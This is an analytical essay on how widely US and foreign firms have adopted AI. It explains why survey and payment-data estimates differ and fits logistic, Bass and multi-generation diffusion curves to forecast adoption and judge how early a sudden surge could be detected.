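The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asked 1,032 executives in November 2025 which of seven AI technologies their firms used, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. The share using at least one was 78%, and the share using language models for text generation was 54%. Yotzov and colleagues combined these answers with surveys from three other countries and arrived at 69%. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, reports that a revision in October 2026 raised the 69% to 78%. The newer survey, from May to July 2026, added Canada, Mexico and South Africa, so the two figures cover different sets of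 countries.

Payment data provide a check on self-reported adoption. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a rate of 55.9% for September 2026. Ramp's measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and its customers may not be typical firms.

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Latest US figure |
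|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Firms, all weighted equally | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% (October 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Ramp AI Index | Firms in Ramp's payment data | Any payment for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% (November 2025) |

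### Why the figures differ so much

Allen thinks the survey estimates differ mainly because of which firms each survey represents. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by employment, so its 78% is the share of employees who work at firms that use AI. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes the 78% as the share of US firms, but counting each respondent equally gives 69%.

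Weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests. In a supplement to the Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026, weighting firms' answers by employment raised adoption from 18% to 32% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). That closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Small and medium-sized firms in the executives' survey use language models at similar rates, so a different mix of firm sizes would not close the rest of the gap.

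The remaining 46 points probably come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. An executive who reads a list of seven technologies may recall uses that a general question about AI would miss. Census respondents may think the Bureau is asking only about substantial use. Before the latest rewording, about one in ten did not know whether their business used AI. Allen adds that senior managers may feel pressure to say that their firms use it.

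The Census survey may also miss some use by employees. In the supplement, firms that report any use of AI by their workers account for 41% of employment. Yet the Real-Time Population Survey found that 35% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. If both figures are right, about 86% of the employees at those firms use AI in a given week. The two surveys cover slightly different workers, but a more likely explanation is that some managers don't know their staff use AI, or that people who answer online surveys use AI more than others.

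### Adoption in other countries

In 2025, 20% of firms with at least ten employees in OECD countries used AI, compared with 52% of those with at least 250, according to OECD figures reported in WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). The OECD projects that without more government support, adoption will reach about 45% of all firms and more than 80% of large ones by 2030, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

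Comparisons of AI adoption between countries are safest within a single survey. The OECD's 52% for large firms is well above the Census Bureau's figure of about 30% for large American firms in early 2026, yet American firms report the highest adoption in the executives' survey, which asks firms in seven countries similar questions. The World Bank also finds higher adoption among American firms (42.7%) than Indian ones (23.4%), according to Orrell, but its American figure is more than twice the Census Bureau's for late 2025.

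### How much of their work firms give to AI

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Among firms whose workers use AI themselves, 65% report that they use it for three or fewer kinds of task, mainly writing, analysing documents and searching for information.

Daily use also lags behind overall use. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job, and 12% used it every day. Both shares had grown by about a third in a year, so about three in ten users still used it daily.

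Firms may be using AI for a wider range of tasks even where few are left to adopt it. The Tribune reports that in Goldman Sachs's survey of its small-business alumni, adoption rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. The annual gain shrank from 21 points to 9, but the share of users applying AI to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. The share using it to write marketing content fell from 74% to 65%. Users appear to be adding harder uses and dropping some of the easy ones, though firms that adopted in 2026 may also want different things from those that adopted in 2024.

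A count of adopters does not measure how much a company's use of AI grows after it first adopts it. The software company in the earlier examples becomes an adopter when it first uses AI to write a marketing email. The count stays the same if the company later gives half of its programming to AI agents, which is a far bigger change for its staff.

### Spending

Total spending on AI depends on the number of adopters and how much each one spends. Suppose 50 of 100 firms use AI and each spends $1,000 a month. A year later, 55 use it and each spends $3,000. The number of adopters has risen by 10%, while total spending has more than tripled, from $50,000 to $165,000 a month.

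Some evidence suggests that average spending on AI is already high. In the revised version of Yotzov and colleagues' paper, a group of American executives expected their firms to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026. An assistant at $25 a month costs only $300 a year per employee, so the average must include much more than subscriptions. A few firms building their own systems could account for much of it.

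AI spending has not surged at smaller firms. Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America Report* (2026) puts yearly growth in AI-related spending at about 20% for mid-sized firms and 18% for small ones as of August 2026. The share of American workers using generative AI for their job also rose by about a fifth between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If the bank's clients are typical, spending at these firms grew about as fast as the number of users, so spending per user hardly changed. The spending figures are the bank's own and leave out the largest firms, where a surge would matter most.

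Heavy use may be limited to a few kinds of work. Allen suggests that the tokens used in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the present investment in AI. That would fit Demirer and colleagues' finding that programming makes up nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter. Spending on programming agents could then rise very steeply without changing how most industries work.

### Whether industries rise together

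Allen's figures for late 2025 fit neither of two patterns that adoption thresholds could produce. If thresholds were bunched across the whole economy, industries should have similar adoption rates that rise together. If each industry waited for its own breakthrough, adoption would stay flat in some industries while it rose in others.

| Industry | Firms using AI (Census Bureau) | Workers using generative AI (Real-Time Population Survey) |
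|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

The two surveys rank the industries almost identically, although one is of firms and the other of workers. Adoption differs even more when firms are grouped by both industry and size. Bonney and colleagues put adoption at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

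Adoption grew in many industries at once. If a single driver were moving past thresholds that had the same spread in every industry, the log-odds of adoption would rise by about the same amount in each, whatever its starting level. In the year to November 2025, the log-odds that a worker used generative AI rose by about 0.7 in manufacturing and 0.6 in both finance and professional services. Manufacturing had the fastest percentage growth, 58%, but it started from only 25% of workers. The rise for the whole workforce was 0.4, so some other industries moved more slowly. These figures are rough because the survey has only a few hundred respondents in each industry.

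The laggards are years behind the leaders. The log-odds of adoption by all firms rose by about 0.5 a year between the first and last rows of the twelve-week table. At that pace, hotels and restaurants would need about four years to reach the rate that information firms reported in December 2025. The same calculation with the workers' survey gives about five years. The order of sectors has also been stable. The FRED Blog notes that the information sector has had the highest adoption in Ramp's data since 2023, with finance close behind.

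Finance is a partial exception to the parallel growth across industries. Its adoption rate in the Census survey rose by 127% in the year to September 2025, compared with a median of 76% for five large industries. It also kept growing steadily when most of the others slowed in the second quarter. Some banks and insurers may have been waiting for the same thing before adopting AI, but the data don't show what it was.

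Industry also only partly explains who adopts AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a Washington Center for Equitable Growth summary of research based on the Real-Time Population Survey, suggests that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others don't may be as important as understanding what work the technology can do. Differences between people would spread adoption out over time even if one AI system suited all their tasks.

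### Looking for jumps after new releases

A release that pushed 5% of firms to adopt at once should raise the Census rate by about five percentage points from one survey to the next. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the largest rise between consecutive surveys was 1.1 points and the largest fall was 1.4. With about 20,000 responses per survey, changes of this size could be mostly chance, but a jump of three points would have stood out.

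This doesn't prove that thresholds are widely spread, because delays in adoption could hide a jump in the number of firms for which AI is worthwhile. With the delay used in an earlier example (λ = 0.5), a release that made AI worthwhile for 20% of all firms in one day would raise adoption by less than one percentage point in the first month.

A jump in adoption in a single industry could also go unnoticed in the national rate. Suppose information firms are 2% of all businesses and their adoption rises from 37% to 77%. The national rate would then rise by 0.8 points, and it often moves at least that much between surveys. The Bureau's figures for single industries are even noisier. In health care and social assistance, the rate rose by more than three points between consecutive surveys three times in less than a year, and once it fell by three points.

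FRED Blog reports that in Ramp's data, overall AI adoption rose steadily while the share of businesses paying Anthropic accelerated sharply in early 2026. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) puts the increase in Anthropic's share at 21.8 percentage points between January and July. The share paying OpenAI had levelled off after rising through most of 2025. Most of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying for AI, since overall adoption would otherwise have surged too.

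The surge followed the release of stronger coding agents in late 2025, and Anthropic's models are relatively good at agentic tasks. Many firms that already used AI may therefore have passed a second threshold, the one for giving programming work to agents, within a few months of each other. That would be bunching, but only in one use of AI and among existing adopters. Some of the surge could instead come from customers switching suppliers for the same work. Ramp says that 52% of the businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic now use both, which suggests that many added Anthropic and kept OpenAI, but the share alone doesn't show what they use each one for.

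During the same months, the share of firms using AI in the Census survey grew unusually slowly. It rose by one percentage point between the twelve weeks ending 25 January and the twelve weeks ending 19 April, less than in either of the next two periods. Any effect of the coding agents on firms that had not yet adopted AI was small or delayed.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. A sudden advance in AI should push adoption above those expectations. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison of expected and actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, slightly over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and slightly over 21% were.

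More recently, firms have underestimated adoption. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of firms in surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to use AI within six months. By the end of October, 25% were using it. The two-point gap is small and the question had changed by then, but a widening gap would be an early sign that adoption was becoming harder to predict.

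## Fitting diffusion curves to the AI data

A forecaster can estimate how long the rest of AI adoption will take by fitting an S-curve to the survey figures and extending it. The estimate depends heavily on the curve's ceiling, and the figures so far contain almost no information about where that ceiling is.

### A fit by hand

On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the logarithm of p/(K − p) rises by the same amount n every year, where p is the share of firms that have adopted. Two observations are enough to estimate n:

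n = [ln(p₂/(K − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(K − p₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

The 10–90 time is then 4.39/n. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, reports that AI use, as measured by the Census Bureau's old question, rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rose from −3.03 to −2.20 in 1.7 years, so n is 0.49 and the 10–90 time is about nine years. If the starting point is the figure in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), n is about 0.54 and the 10–90 time is eight years.

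The new question allows a better fit, because Kent Applied lists all 24 surveys that used it before the "Super Intelligence" rewording. The share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A least-squares line through the log-odds of the 24 readings has a slope of 0.50 per year (standard error 0.02).

| Data | Assumed ceiling | n (per year) | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question, January 2024 to September 2025 | 100% | 0.49 | 8.9 years |
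| Old question, same period | 50% | 0.53 | 8.3 years |
| New question, November 2025 to October 2026 | 100% | 0.50 | 8.8 years |
| New question, same period | 50% | 0.67 | 6.5 years |
| Both questions, joined as if they were the same | 100% | 0.70 | 6.3 years |

For the new question with a 100% ceiling, the 95% confidence interval for the 10–90 time is 8.0 to 9.8 years. This is too narrow, because it allows only for scatter around the curve and assumes that growth was steady. The first 12 surveys, up to 19 April 2026, give an n of 0.39 and a 10–90 time of 11 years. The last 12 give 0.65 and 6.7 years. The two values of n differ by more than three times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

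Part of the acceleration could come from the survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the Bureau draws a new sample every year, and the latest change came at the end of July 2026. But growth sped up before then, with n rising from 0.30 between the twelve weeks ending in January and those ending in April to 0.51 between April and July.

The last row of the table shows the result if a forecaster ignores that the survey question became broader. The measured share rose from 10% to 17.3% in two months, which would take about 15 months at the fitted pace, so the forecaster would mistake a change of wording for growth. A safer method is to fit one growth rate but let the curve shift when the wording changes. This still misses some real growth, because the government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025.

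Changing the survey question can also change the ceiling. If the old question counted a constant 58% of the firms that the new one counts, a 100% ceiling on the new question would be a 58% ceiling on the old. The "Super Intelligence" wording has had less effect so far. The fitted curve predicts 24.2% and 24.6% for the two surveys since it was introduced, and the actual results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

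### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Very different curves fit the new question about equally well. The table compares two logistic curves and a straight line, using the 24 surveys.

| Curve | Typical error | Forecast for October 2027 | Forecast for October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100% ceiling | 0.45 points | 34% | 70% |
| Logistic, 50% ceiling | 0.49 points | 32% | 47% |
| Straight line | 0.50 points | 32% | 56% |

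The forecasts differ by up to 23 points by 2030, but another year of data would hardly separate them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) fitted a separate straight line for each size of firm, using 26 surveys. Straight lines are reasonable for describing a single year and require no assumption about a ceiling on adoption.

A ceiling affects adoption data only by slowing growth. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth in adoption falls every period, whatever the ceiling. But the Census Bureau's twelve-week averages grew faster each period during 2026, by 5.8%, then 9.9%, then 12.1%. A program fitting a logistic curve to these averages would therefore choose the highest ceiling allowed.

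Once growth has begun to slow, the estimate tends to err in the other direction. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that when researchers fit the Bass model to a short series, the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observation, and the estimate of q, the coefficient of imitation, is too high. As they add later years, the estimated ceiling rises and the estimate of q falls. This happens because, over a short stretch of the curve, a low ceiling reached quickly looks much like a high ceiling reached slowly.

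Two studies of home solar panels show the difficulty of fitting a Bass model to data from only part of the adoption process. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), the model's forecasts for later quarters were wrong by 47% on average, because adoption had not yet taken on an S-shape. A model of how households weigh the costs and benefits of buying now or later was wrong by 16%. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted installations from June 2016 onwards and could not distinguish p, the coefficient of innovation, from zero, and the Bass and logistic curves fit equally well. The Census series on AI also starts after the first adopters, at almost 4%, so a forecaster would learn little about p from it.

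Forecasters can instead take the missing parameters from elsewhere. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists three approaches for products with no sales history: managers' opinions, parameters borrowed from similar products, and Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data arrive. But borrowed values can be out of date. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of Bass-type models, repeats a complaint that marketers lack recent estimates.

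Other surveys of AI use also leave the ceiling uncertain. In the executives' survey, 78% of American firms already use at least one of seven technologies, which is far above a 50% ceiling. But the Census Bureau's measure is stricter, so a 50% ceiling could still be right for it.

A forecast that gives no ceiling is equally ambiguous about speed. The OECD projection reported by Kommersant has adoption rising from 20.3% of firms in 2025 to about 45% in 2030. With a 100% ceiling, this implies an n of 0.23, less than half the American pace, and a 10–90 time of 19 years. With a 50% ceiling, it implies an n of 0.52 and a 10–90 time of 8.5 years.

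### Published fits

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) contains one of the few published fits to data on AI purchases. It reweights Ramp's figures on the share of businesses paying for AI to match the mix of American industries. The share was approaching 40%, and a simple S-curve reached about 80% by 2028. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that passes through 40% in mid-2025 and 80% in mid-2028 gives 58% for September 2026. Ramp's own figure for that month was 55.9%, which is close to the forecast, though the two series are weighted differently and most curves agree one year ahead.

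Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, fitted a logistic to nine yearly results from McKinsey's survey of AI use in companies, from 2017 to 2025. They found an n of 0.25, which implies a 10–90 time of nearly 18 years. The r² was 0.70, which is low for a series that mostly rises, and they acknowledge that adoption did not follow a clean S-curve. The survey covers every kind of machine learning and analytics, so the data mix older systems with generative AI. They also fitted a logistic to AI's share of job advertisements on Indeed, with an n of 0.13 and an r² of 0.39. That share measures demand for workers with AI skills, which need not follow firms' use of AI.

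Gupta and Kumar used neither estimate in their own forecast of how AI agents will affect jobs. They chose an n of 0.85 for the San Francisco area, 0.62 for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 0.48 for New York. They based these values partly on patents, venture capital and job advertisements, and chose the ceilings in a similar way. They argued that 0.85 was plausible because it lies between McKinsey's 0.25 and an upper limit of 2.1.

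The upper limit comes from a projection by the research firm Gartner that the share of business applications containing AI agents would rise from under 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026. An eightfold rise in a year implies an annual growth rate of 2.1 if growth is exponential, but about 2.5 if it follows a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling. A range from 0.25 to 2.1 is so wide that almost any value would look plausible.

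The choice of n largely determines the result. With an n of 0.40 in San Francisco, 2.5% of the occupations Gupta and Kumar studied pass their line for moderate risk by 2027. With 0.85 the share is 70.8%, and with 1.20 it is 87.3%. They report this and argue that the ranking of cities stays the same. It does, but they assumed that ranking when they gave San Francisco the highest n and the highest ceiling.

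*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* contains a fit to actual use of an AI tool, by 1,200 employees of an unnamed large company over 78 weeks. Its model adds interest that fades to lasting use that builds up:

use = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

From 40 observations, the estimates were N₀ = 22.5, α = 0.045 a week, U = 33.2 and β = 0.028 a week. The typical error was 0.41, compared with 1.76 for a logistic curve and 1.84 for the Bass model. But use of the tool fell before it recovered, and neither the logistic nor the Bass curve can fall, so both were bound to fit worse.

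The published estimates also do not reproduce the dip they are supposed to explain. In this model, use is lowest after

ln(αN₀ / βU) / (α − β)

weeks, which is 5 with these numbers, and it has dropped by only 0.2 points by then. The paper puts the low point at 18.3 weeks. This makes the parameters hard to trust, though the pattern of early enthusiasm followed by a dip is plausible for a new tool and would mislead anyone who fitted an S-curve to the first few months.

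*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted the Gompertz curve to the adoption of several technologies. This S-curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling, earlier than the logistic curve does. Language models had the highest estimated growth rate, but they are very new, so the estimate may be too high for the reason Van den Bulte and Lilien described.

None of these fits is good evidence of when AI adoption will level off. Epoch AI's fit has passed its first test, but Epoch AI does not claim to have measured the ceiling.

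### Comparison with earlier technologies

Epoch AI also compared AI with twentieth-century household technologies, such as electricity and microwave ovens. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households, and telephones took about six. In the fitted trend, the time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years for technologies introduced in 1900 to around 17 for those introduced in 2000. For a technology introduced in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the trend predicts 8 years to reach 10% of households and 13 years to reach 70%.

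ChatGPT was much faster. By Epoch AI's estimate, 10% of Americans used it weekly after just under two years, and 30% did about six months later. A logistic with a 100% ceiling through those two points has an n of 2.7 and a 10–90 time of 1.6 years. Epoch AI estimated the shares indirectly, by multiplying the number of weekly users worldwide by the American share of visits to the website. Daily use was lower, at 7.4% of Americans in March 2025.

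But firms' use of AI does not look unusually fast by this standard. On Epoch AI's trend, a technology takes about five years to go from 10% to 70% of households. Firms would take about six years to cover the same range at the pace measured by the Census Bureau's new question, assuming adoption eventually reaches 100%.

The comparison with households has several weaknesses. Epoch AI included only technologies that had reached 70% adoption, which leaves out those that stalled, though it says this doesn't substantially change its conclusions. A household had to buy a telephone and wait for a line, while anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free. Trying a chatbot is also a much smaller step than changing how a firm works. The starting date is debatable, since counting from GPT-3, an earlier language model, would add two years to the adoption time.

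### Successive generations

A single S-curve assumes that the product stays the same while it spreads, but AI models change. Each new generation lowers the cost or raises the success rate, so more firms pass their adoption thresholds. It can also do work that earlier models could not, which raises the curve's ceiling.

John Norton and Frank Bass modelled this in 1987 for generations of computer memory chips. Suppose the first generation would eventually have m₁ users and the second adds m₂ more. F₁ and F₂ are the Bass curves for each generation, starting at its release. The numbers using each generation are then

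S₁ = F₁m₁(1 − F₂)

S₂ = F₂(m₂ + F₁m₁)

The second generation takes users from the first and also attracts its own. Adding the users of both generations gives F₁m₁ + F₂m₂, so total adoption is a sum of S-curves whose ceiling rises with each release.

Suppose three generations of AI arrive two years apart, each eventually brings in another 20% of firms, and each takes two years to go from 10% to 90% of its own ceiling. Total adoption is 2% after one year, 10% after two, and 20% after three, and then rises by 10 percentage points a year until it approaches its ceiling of 60%. Total adoption takes 4.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the first three years gets a ceiling of 23%, because the first generation has nearly finished spreading and the second has barely begun.

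*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls this mistake "low ceiling bias". It replaces the single curve with three, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI, with ceilings of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5 on a ten-point scale. Three curves are more realistic than one, but three logistic curves have nine parameters, and a year of Census data is not enough to estimate even one ceiling. The ceilings also still add up to a fixed total of ten, which leaves no room for a fourth wave.

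Norton and Bass's equations use the same curve, F₂, for existing users who upgrade and for new ones who join. With AI, existing users seem to upgrade much faster than new ones join. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moves to the latest version within two months, while the Census Bureau's count of firms using AI grows over years. A new model can therefore change what existing users do almost at once, and a curve fitted to the number of adopters would not show this change.

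### Whether the curves could give warning

Young's acceleration tests can rule out some explanations for the recent figures. If adoption spreads only by contact, its growth rate divided by A(1 − A), where A is the share that has adopted, must fall over time. On the Census Bureau's new question, this ratio rose from 0.39 in the first 12 surveys to 0.65 in the last 12, assuming a 100% ceiling. A lower ceiling makes the rise steeper. Even with no ceiling, growth relative to current adoption rose from 0.32 to 0.51 a year.

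The old question shows a similar pattern. Allen finds that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies an n of about 0.56, up from 0.46 the year before. Contact between firms therefore cannot explain the data if the product stays the same, but it could still matter if better models made each conversation more persuasive.

If firms learn from other firms' results, adoption should slow just after launch. The Census series cannot test this because it began ten months after ChatGPT appeared. Social thresholds and an accelerating outside driver can both make adoption grow faster than exponentially. If thresholds follow a normal distribution, the driver would have had to move at 0.17 standard deviations a year in early 2026 and 0.37 by the autumn. Rapid progress in AI could explain the acceleration in adoption, and so could a cluster of thresholds that the normal distribution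 leaves out. The adoption data alone favour neither explanation.

Firms' expectations have been about as accurate as a fitted curve during ordinary growth, but neither method has yet been tested on an abrupt change. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption was in line with this by the end of June.

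If adoption growth suddenly tripled from its present pace, a forecaster would see it in the Census figures within about two months. Adoption would rise by about 1.1 percentage points per survey instead of 0.4, so after three surveys it would be more than 2 points above the fitted curve, nearly five times the typical error. Two months is early enough to detect a wave that takes several years, but a wave with a 10–90 time of seven weeks would already be over.

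Earlier warning would have to come from growth at low levels of adoption. In the earlier example, where the cost falls by 26% a year, adoption takes 11 months to go from 1% to 2% if thresholds are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and less than ten weeks if they are highly correlated (ρ = 0.96). In the correlated case, adoption takes another 16 months to reach 50%, so measuring the early growth would give useful warning.

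The overall Census rate cannot provide this notice, because it passed 2% before the survey began asking about AI and it counts a firm as soon as the firm uses any AI tool. Researchers would need to track each demanding use separately, such as agents that pay refunds without review, starting while almost no firms have adopted it.
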